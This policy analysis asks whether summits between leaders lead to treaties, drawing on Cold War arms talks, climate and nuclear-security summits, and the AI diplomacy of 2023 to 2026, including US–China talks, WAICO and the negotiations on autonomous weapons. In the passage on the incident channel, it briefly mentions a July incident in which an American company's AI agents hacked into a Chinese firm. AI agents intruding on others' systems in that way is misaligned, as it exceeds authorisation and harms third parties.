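President Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, first met in Geneva in November 1985. Their negotiators had resumed arms talks earlier that year, after the Soviet side walked out in 1983. The two leaders did not agree on any arms cuts, but they declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised to meet again.

By September 1986 the talks had made little progress. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan proposing "a quick one-on-one meeting" to work out instructions for their officials on two or three specific questions. The Americans accepted but expected only to prepare for a later summit, as Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) show in *The Reykjavik File*, a collection of declassified records from both countries.

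At Reykjavik, on 11 and 12 October, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove all American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted Reagan to confine research on missile defences in space to laboratories for ten years. Officials from both countries worked through the night, but the American team negotiated largely from its January proposals, which the leaders had already gone beyond. The next day Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to have no medium-range missiles in Europe and a small number elsewhere. But Gorbachev would accept this only as part of the whole package, and the summit failed because the two leaders could not agree on the word "laboratories".

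Both governments then made an agreement harder to reach. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, recount that on 30 October the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, decided it could accept testing anywhere except in space, but would not tell the Americans until they had defined "laboratory". George Shultz, the US secretary of state, wanted to discuss exactly what each side could test, but the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, opposed this and won. The Soviet foreign minister therefore never revealed the concession.

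In February 1987 the Politburo agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately. Shultz went to Moscow in April and returned with the outline of a deal to eliminate them worldwide. He still had to win over NATO allies, and West Germany had to give up its own Pershing missiles. In September the American and Soviet governments announced an agreement in principle, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December. The treaty let each side inspect the other's sites, sometimes without notice. The United States later announced its withdrawal, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

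The same two leaders could not repeat this for long-range weapons. Gorbachev wanted to sign a treaty on them when Reagan visited Moscow in 1988, but American security officials worked to slow the talks down, and the Soviet military resisted further concessions. The two countries did not sign such a treaty until 1991, after Reagan had left office.

### The Nuclear Security Summits and Copenhagen

President Obama's Nuclear Security Summits, held every two years from 2010 to 2016, were meant to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Forty-seven countries took part in the first one, in Washington. Leaders pledged actions by their own countries, such as removing dangerous material or improving security. According to the White House (2016), which had an interest in reporting success, they made more than 260 commitments at the first three summits and carried out over three-quarters of them.

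The summits also revived a treaty that diplomats had already written. A 2005 amendment to a convention on protecting nuclear material still needed many more ratifications to enter into force. Holgate, who helped organise the summits for Obama, reports that ratifications rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016. Several countries ratified just before the last meeting, and the amendment took effect in May 2016. Even the host, the United States, did not ratify it until July 2015, after promising to do so in 2010.

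Russia had more weapons-usable nuclear material than any other country. It withdrew from preparations for the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, the last in the series, according to the Global Summitry Project's *Improving Nuclear Security* (2021). Most of the world's stock is held by militaries, and countries at that summit did not find a way to make progress on it, according to NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report*. The series therefore worked best where each country could act alone, which makes it a poor model for slowing frontier AI, where countries would need to act together.

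In Bali in 2007, governments agreed on a mandate and a deadline for the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009. But when diplomats arrived in Copenhagen, their drafts were still long and full of unresolved alternatives, and they disagreed about which countries had to cut emissions and whether the result would be binding.

More than 100 leaders came to finish the work. On the last day, Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote a short accord among themselves. Venezuela, Bolivia and a few other countries objected, so under the consensus rule the conference could only "take note" of the accord. Governments put much of it into formal decisions a year later, including the goal of limiting warming to 2°C, but they did not adopt a new treaty until 2015.

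Bringing leaders in too early is risky because nobody more senior can break the deadlock if they fail to agree. The Reykjavik summit also ended without an agreement, but only two governments had to recover from the failure, and they had narrowed their main differences.

### Whether summits cause treaties

Leaders often meet because their officials already have something for them to sign, so a treaty that follows a summit is weak evidence that the summit caused it. Nixon told Kissinger in 1971, "If we get SALT, we'll get the summit." Officials had also done most of the work before the Washington summit in 1987.

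Documents from before a meeting are better evidence because they show what each side was already prepared to offer. According to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Soviet military planners had drafted a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by the summer of 1985. They waited until after the Geneva summit to show it to Gorbachev, who had learned there that Reagan also wanted abolition. So the summit affected the plan's timing and reception much more than its content. In 1981, Reagan had already proposed eliminating medium-range missiles.

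The Reykjavik summit has a stronger claim to having helped bring about a treaty. American officials had expected to discuss a limit of between 5,500 and 6,400 warheads on ballistic missiles, but the leaders discussed abolishing these missiles altogether. Gorbachev had planned many of his concessions in Moscow, but he needed a meeting with Reagan to get past negotiators who were still working from older positions. The 1987 treaty also had other causes. The Soviet Union could no longer afford the arms race, and Reagan needed a success after the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran.

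Meetings that leaders arrange for unrelated reasons are a fairer test of whether summits start negotiations. Glassboro comes closest, because Kosygin was in the United States for a UN debate on another subject. Johnson pushed hard for arms talks, but Kosygin took a year to agree. This suggests that talking face to face achieves little when one side isn't ready, though one meeting during the Vietnam War can't prove much.

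Goodby thinks that if his agency and Macmillan had not kept pushing, other departments would probably have put off the test ban until Kennedy's expected second term. He has reason to praise his own agency, but the record of the June 1963 meeting also describes officials who preferred other subjects. Kennedy was killed that November, so a delay could easily have kept him from getting the treaty. The missile crisis and Khrushchev's quarrel with China help explain why Moscow wanted an agreement, but the leaders' letters better explain why the talks began that summer.

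Direct contact between leaders probably affects when rivals reach an agreement more than whether they want one. Timing still matters a great deal if a crisis, an election or a new weapon could soon end the chance for one.

### Signs that negotiations have really started

Soon after a summit, the most useful signs that leaders intend to negotiate are a date for the first session and the names of the negotiators. A draft text and new instructions to ministries may take longer to appear, and governments often keep the instructions secret. Friendly statements and photographs are weak evidence, because leaders can produce them whether or not they intend to negotiate.

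| Sign to look for | A case that had it | A case that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides name the same subject | Moscow, July 1963: a ban without underground tests | Glassboro, 1967: Johnson wanted arms talks, Kosygin wanted to discuss Vietnam first |
| A date and place for the first session | Moscow, July 1963 | Glassboro, 1967: Johnson asked repeatedly and got neither |
| Negotiators with authority to agree on a text | Harriman and his British colleague, 1963 | American arms experts at Reykjavik, 1986, still using old proposals |
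| A draft that both sides can work from | The limited test ban, tabled in 1962 | Copenhagen, 2009: too many unresolved alternatives |
| New instructions that ministries follow | Moscow, February 1987: negotiate on medium-range missiles separately | Washington after Reykjavik: Weinberger blocked talks on what "laboratory" meant |
| Work continues after the leaders leave | SALT after the May 1971 announcement | Arms talks after Glassboro: no start date for over a year |

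## AI summits and US–China leaders' meetings, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, national leaders have discussed AI at a series of large summits, each with a different host, and at meetings between American and Chinese leaders, supplemented by occasional talks between the two countries' officials. By early December 2026, neither the summits nor the US–China talks had publicly produced a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, but both show what the two leading AI powers are willing to endorse.

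### Four summits and their promises

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At each summit, the host offered a text that countries could endorse or ignore, so no single state could stop the others from endorsing it.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Russia, which Britain had not invited |
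| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries, including the United States, and the EU | China, although it took part |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power refused |

All four texts are political commitments. At Bletchley, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the danger together. They kept this promise fairly well. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which came out in an interim version in May 2024, a first full version in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

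A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with leading companies that public bodies would test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of these companies had not yet let Britain's new AI Safety Institute do so. By the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release, but companies could still refuse testing.

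In Seoul, companies made the most specific promises. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI and later joined by four more, promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks before the Paris summit, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had published such plans by late 2025, and Zhipu was not one of them. Ministers in Seoul had promised to work on shared risk limits for discussion before Paris, but the Paris statement contains none.

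The French hosts gave more attention to access, jobs and the environment. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the United States did not sign the summit's statement. Britain also refused to sign, but complained that the statement had too little on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. Most of the statement's promises were too general for anyone to show easily that a government had broken one.

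The United States rejoined the signatories in New Delhi, even though Kratsios rejected global governance there. The declaration mainly covered access to AI, skills and economic benefits, and didn't require the United States to do anything.

The summits have attracted more signatures as their texts have moved away from catastrophic risk. Similarly, in Barrett's model of treaties, the most states join when cooperation achieves least. Other countries can go ahead when a great power stays out, as they did without China in Seoul and without the United States in Paris. But they risked little by doing so, since none of the governments accepted a limit that an outsider could exploit.

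### The UN dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts. It limited both to non-military uses of AI. It scheduled the Dialogue's first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The rules call for the co-chairs to summarise each meeting, so there is no negotiated text for a great power to block.

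The United States did not stop the Assembly from creating the panel, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay also opposed. The result shows that Washington has little control over a UN majority, but the panel can only assess evidence and has no power over American companies.

China says it wants the UN to be central to AI governance. Guo Jiakun repeated this on 28 September 2026 and said in the same answer that China would continue its AI talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

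### Talks under Biden

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks while Biden was president.

Biden and Xi themselves got further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was narrow, since AI could still help detect an attack or recommend a response. Neither government offered a way to check the other's systems, but both included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny having made it.

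### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi first discussed AI seriously in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), they discussed guardrails but signed nothing. In July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China was ready to carry out the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026). Lin did not explain what that consensus was.

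The first session took place during trade talks in New York on 20 September, four months after the Beijing summit. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Bessent the American one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry later described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and said that follow-up work would continue within that framework (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

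This arrangement is practical because the trade teams were already in their eighth round of talks and had reasons to keep meeting. They can also link issues, for example by offering tariff cuts in return for progress on AI. Two senior economic officials now lead the talks, so the two sides are better matched than they were in Geneva in 2024. But He and Bessent are not AI specialists, and a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt work on AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended almost the opposite, with technical experts taking part and trade disputes kept out.

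Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The ministry presents these as Xi's views, not as a joint commitment. Trump was less enthusiastic about safeguards, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He said he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

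### The two September texts

Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. The White House published a *Fact Sheet* (2026), whose AI provisions appear in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

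| Subject | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" or "SI" | "AI" throughout, with no mention of a new name |
| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | By November | In November 2026 |
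| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Apart from the name, the provisions match so closely that officials had probably agreed on the wording beforehand. If the two governments ever write a treaty, they would need to define "SI", because a channel for "SI incidents" could be read as covering only systems far more capable than humans. Chinese officials kept saying "AI" after the summit, which is a reason to doubt that they had agreed to change the name.

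The difference between "by" and "in" November matters less. Berkowitz gives the White House deadline as "by November", as does Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the White House set the next exchange for November. An October session would have met only the "by November" deadline. Both governments called the planned session the "next" one, presumably because they counted the New York talks as the first.

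Neither provision on incidents defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. For example, the September texts do not settle whether Washington would have to warn Beijing if an American company's AI agents hacked into a Chinese firm, in a repeat of the July incident at OpenAI. They also do not settle how quickly it would have to give any warning, or whether it would have to identify the model.

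A government might also be slow to give such a warning, which would reveal a weakness in its own systems and perhaps a capability its rival had not known about. It might not even know about an incident unless the company reported it. The channel could still be valuable in an emergency, because a quick message might persuade the other side that an accident was not an attack.

In a separate item, the Chinese and American militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The Chinese text of that item does not mention AI, but a memorandum could help if an AI-controlled aircraft or ship caused a confrontation, particularly if officers on both sides knew whom to call.

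Analysts disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Wang and Kreps could both be right, since a crisis channel requires much less of the two countries than a limit on development would.

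### Before Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said that the United States had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue with China on SI" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said they had agreed to set up the incident channel, which they had already announced in September. He gave no indication in his speech that it was working yet.

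The following Monday, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including those on overseas data centres. The H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could still buy with a licence, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few while they tried to develop their own (AsiaOne).

On the same day, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Mao objected to drawing ideological lines in AI or forming closed, exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). But she did not threaten the leaders' meeting, and it went ahead. Chip controls evidently don't prevent the two governments from talking. It is much less clear that China would accept limits on its AI development while those controls remain.

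### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They were friendly, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng. At the wider summit, Trump again opposed global AI regulation, as the title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates.

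The broadest claim about Trump and Xi's bilateral meeting, that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Thorbecke quotes Trump as speaking of "joint guardrails", without details. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and it reports that the leaders agreed to maintain the tariff truce, whereas the Reuters report in AsiaOne says they left the truce's fate to their next meeting. Trump probably talked about guardrails, but there is no good evidence that he and Xi agreed on any particular one.

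Bessent was more specific on American television the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

If the rule requires human involvement in every military decision, a drone may not choose and attack a target by itself. But if it covers only major operations, a commander could order an attack and let thousands of drones pick their own targets. The narrower version is easier to reconcile with American policy, because that same week in Geneva the United States was opposing a mandate for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

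China's published position was more general. Xi called for the two countries to deal with AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He had said much the same in Washington. A call for human control of AI in general is not a promise about military decisions, so it does not confirm Bessent's account.

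Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement Bessent described. The agreement is therefore weaker than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, which both governments published. Trump and Xi may well have reached an understanding, but officers in either army would not know from the public record what they must or must not do.

Trump and Xi could have mentioned AI in the declaration on nuclear war that they issued with Putin the same day. By the end of 2024, the United States, Britain, France and China had all publicly supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but Russia had not. A sentence committing Russia to the same principle would have been a modest advance, though it is unclear whether anyone proposed one.

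It is also doubtful that officials held the November session promised in September. Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there in November. The Chinese text had promised only an "exchange", so both governments could count the leaders' conversation as keeping that promise. But in the Reuters account of his interview, Bessent did not describe a separate session of officials or give any result from one. The new dialogue has no known results so far.

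### How close the talks are to a negotiation

The US–China talks show some of the signs that marked real negotiations in the past. Both governments have named the same broad subject, the risks and benefits of AI, and two senior officials have led a session. Their contacts have continued after each summit, which did not happen in 1967 after Johnson pressed Kosygin for arms talks.

The two governments have not said publicly whether they intend to negotiate any limits on AI, and they have no known draft. They announced a November session but gave no day or place. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent have authority over trade, but it isn't clear that either can make commitments for their militaries or AI companies. The clearest recent instruction to a US department was to tighten chip controls, which has little to do with a shared limit on AI development.

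The talks are therefore closer to the 1963 hotline than to the test ban that followed it. This judgement could be wrong, because governments sometimes hide their most serious negotiations, as Nixon and Kissinger did in 1971. But a deal on frontier AI would be hard to carry out in secret, because American companies would have to change what they build and thousands of their employees would notice.

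The summit series has a different weakness. Its main subject has changed from catastrophic risk to economic benefits, and governments have never given their delegates a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It does always have a date and a host, and work such as the International AI Safety Report continues between meetings. The summits can spread scientific knowledge and produce promises from companies, but as they are now, they are unlikely to produce binding limits unless some of the governments start separate negotiations.

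### What to watch next

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, so AI may get little time. AsiaOne reports that Bessent is approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

The most useful result would be a date and a list of attendees for the next session of officials. A written definition of an AI incident would show that the channel was becoming a working arrangement. If both governments published the same sentence on the role of humans in military decisions, that would settle whether Bessent's broader or narrower version was correct. Another general statement about guardrails would add very little.

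The two armed forces could finish the military memorandum without waiting for a leaders' meeting. In 2027 Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit, the UN dialogue is due to meet in New York, and Britain will hold the G20 presidency. Willing countries could use any of these to announce treaty negotiations. An invitation with a draft text and a voting rule would be a much stronger sign of progress than another declaration with more signatures.

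## AI treaties signed or attempted so far

Summits and US–China talks have produced only political commitments on AI, but some governments have tried to write binding agreements. The Council of Europe has a convention on AI and human rights, and China has used a treaty to found an organisation for AI cooperation. A third effort, to ban or restrict autonomous weapons, began in 2014 but has not produced a treaty. None of the three has the support of both the United States and China.

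### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and eight other non-members helped negotiate it. China took no part, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022. The signatories included the European Union, Britain and the United States, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*.

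A government that joins the convention must keep its use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must assess the risks of AI systems before and during use. If an AI system significantly affects someone's rights, that person must be able to get enough information to challenge the result. The government must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though the convention bans none.

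These duties apply fully only to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government may apply the same duties or address the risks another way. Governments don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it doesn't cover national defence or most research on systems that aren't yet available for use. The convention therefore largely doesn't cover a company training a frontier model in a member country, and it doesn't stop that country's army from putting the model in a weapon.

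The United States helped secure the exemption for companies. It wanted the convention to cover only public bodies, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies too. The final text lets each government choose. The Biden administration signed the convention the day it opened for signature, but the Trump administration rejects global AI governance, so ratification is very unlikely. The other negotiators may have weakened the text for a country that will never join, although other governments also wanted flexibility.

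The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Nobody had ratified it by June 2025, when the European Commission proposed that the EU do so, in a package that included *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The EU would count towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. No great power has to ratify the convention for it to take effect, so the United States cannot block it by refusing.

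The convention is good evidence that the great powers need not lead an agreement in which each government mainly promises to protect people from its own officials. Someone in Norway who can challenge an automated decision about their benefits gains from that right whatever China does. But the convention does not show whether the great powers must join an agreement on frontier AI, because it hardly restricts frontier AI.

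### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China instead built an institution first, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. WAICO is independent of the UN, according to Caixin Global (2026), though UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony.

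Neither the United States nor any other major Western democracy signed, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* notes that India also stayed out. India's absence is awkward for China, which presents the organisation as serving the Global South. Washington's draft letter of August 2026, which warned its partners against joining, may have kept some countries away.

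The known terms of the agreement deal mostly with WAICO itself. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that the agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. The RCC, a telecoms body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists more practical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software. Neither account mentions any limit on how members train, release or use AI. The agreement is a treaty, since countries have to ratify it, but its members seem to have promised only to cooperate through the organisation.

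The most concrete benefits so far are promises from China. Fortune (2026) reports that Xi offered 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings and offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. A thousand places a year is not many for the developing world. Still, a government gives up very little by joining and may receive something useful, so the long membership list is weak evidence that members agree with China about how to govern AI.

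WAICO has since grown, but it is still being organised. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong. One of them, Georgia, had also signed the Council of Europe convention, so a country can evidently sign both. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes the leadership and governance as unsettled at that stage. On 6 November, China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO now had 38 founding members, but he still spoke of preparations to set it up, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

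WAICO shows that one of the two leading AI powers can create an international body without the other. It also offers some support for the claim that a great power must lead, because China supplied the proposal, the headquarters and the incentives, and Laos or Togo probably could not have gathered 38 members the same way. But China led other countries into cooperation that requires little of them. WAICO would become a precedent for an agreement on frontier AI only if China persuaded them to accept limits and accepted the same limits itself.

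### Autonomous weapons: the talks since 2014

The longest-running effort concerns autonomous weapons. Members of the CCW, the consensus forum in Geneva, began informal talks on them in May 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the members adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

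At the previous review conference, in December 2021, most participants wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the conference could not agree to start negotiations. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. In 2023 the members told the expert group to draft the "elements" of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The group's draft follows a two-part approach that many governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have supported. A treaty would ban weapons that nobody could use within the laws of war, for example because their users cannot predict or control what they will hit. It would allow other autonomous weapons under conditions, such as limits on the types of target and on the area and length of an attack. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft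 was good enough to begin negotiations.

States frustrated with the CCW had meanwhile taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. But the resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Another resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. That November the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third, which called on the CCW group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations. The vote was 156 to 5, and this time the United States and Russia both voted against it.

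These large majorities exaggerate the support for a treaty, because a government could vote for more discussion and still oppose binding rules, as the United States did in 2023. A better measure is the count kept by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Jurist reports that midway through the November 2026 conference, the coalition found 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is about half the world's countries, though a state that is open to negotiating might not sign.

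### What the Geneva conference decided

The seven countries that had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol did not get them. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing reporting by Politico and NPR, says that negotiators announced on 21 November that the expert group would instead "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028. The members will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

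The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was also fairly positive, though ABC News reports that she admitted one could call the glass half empty. Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate one.

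The diplomats made progress, since their old mandate was to list the elements of an instrument and the new one is to write it. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) will still decide by consensus in 2028, so a government that blocked a binding protocol this year can let the experts draft one for two years and then block its adoption.

### Who opposed binding rules

Reports of the conference differ on how responsible the United States was for the result. Jurist holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible. The Associated Press story in ABC News says advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia", while the Swissinfo report that Ziegler quotes singles out the United States among the opponents. The record suggests that Russia obstructed the conference most, but that the United States also opposed a binding treaty.

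| State | Earlier record | Geneva, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Voted against the UN resolutions of 2023 and 2025; argued in a 2024 paper that talks must also respect states' defence interests | Objected to the agenda, blocked formal negotiations and kept out observers, including the EU |
| United States | Proposed a voluntary code in 2021; voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2025 one | Proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
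| China | Backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2018, with a narrow definition; abstained in 2023 | Not among the opponents that EU diplomats named to Politico |
| Britain | Voted for the 2023 resolution | Resisted binding rules, according to the same diplomats |
| France | Voted for the 2023 resolution | Wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and voluntary parts |

Russia could stop a treaty mandate alone because one objection was enough, so the outcome doesn't show whether the United States would have vetoed it too. American opposition to binding rules is well established and predates Trump, since the Biden administration proposed the voluntary code in 2021. Under Trump, the United States began to vote against even a resolution that pointed towards negotiations. In October 2026 the Pentagon also set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which gives it more to lose from strict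 limits.

The United States and Russia both accepted the final compromise. The United States had proposed five years of discussion but agreed to two years of drafting, and Russia allowed a mandate that could in principle end in a treaty. These were small concessions, because both countries can still say no in 2028.

China's position is the least clear. In 2018 it said it wanted a short protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once started and that can teach themselves behaviour beyond what humans expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. A drone that finds and kills people by itself but obeys an order to return would not meet the definition, so China could sign a ban on its own terms and keep most of the autonomous weapons that worry other countries. It has been content to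 let Russia and the United States take the blame for the deadlock, or at least has had little need to object while they did.

Opposition also came from outside the great powers. The two EU diplomats told Politico that South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, and Germany preferred the vaguer "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Several of these countries make or export advanced weapons. If Russia and the United States changed their positions, it would therefore help a great deal, but it might not be enough under a consensus rule.

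The conference supports the claim that great powers must not block an agreement, as long as it is negotiated in a forum where they have the power to block it. It provides little evidence that they must lead, because seven smaller countries wrote the main proposal and roughly half the world was at least willing to discuss it. It also doesn't show that they must join, because there is still no treaty without them whose effects we could observe.

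### Ways around the consensus rule

Supporters of a treaty could take negotiations outside the CCW in two ways. Willing governments could organise a separate conference, as Canada did for the Mine Ban Treaty. Alternatively, the General Assembly could mandate negotiations within the UN that would be open to every state but let a majority decide.

The best precedent for the second route is the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020, while Russia has not signed. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and Trump announced in 2019 that the country would not become a party.

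This precedent is encouraging because the majority got around the veto in less than a week. It offers less hope for agreements that great powers oppose, since the three countries that blocked the text were not great powers and the United States sided with the majority. On autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia would probably both vote no.

Supporters would probably have enough votes in the General Assembly to start treaty negotiations. Abstentions do not count there, so if the 98 states on the campaigners' list voted yes, they would have a two-thirds majority against as many as 49 opponents. Only five states voted no in the committee in 2025. A vote to start negotiations would attract more opposition, but probably fewer than 50 no votes.

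Campaigners are the most eager to leave the CCW. After the conference, Løvold argued for another forum, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that the decision amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years." Russia has a veto in the CCW, which helps explain why it has long insisted that the subject belongs there.

The governments that proposed the protocol have been more cautious. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving Geneva with nothing. They would have had less to fear if they had been ready to start their own negotiations the next month. They may not want to lose France and Germany, which might accept some binding rules in the CCW but hesitate to join a treaty that the United States opposed. They also have a respectable argument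 for staying in the CCW, which includes the countries with the most advanced weapons. A text those countries helped write is more likely to deal with weapons that armies actually use.

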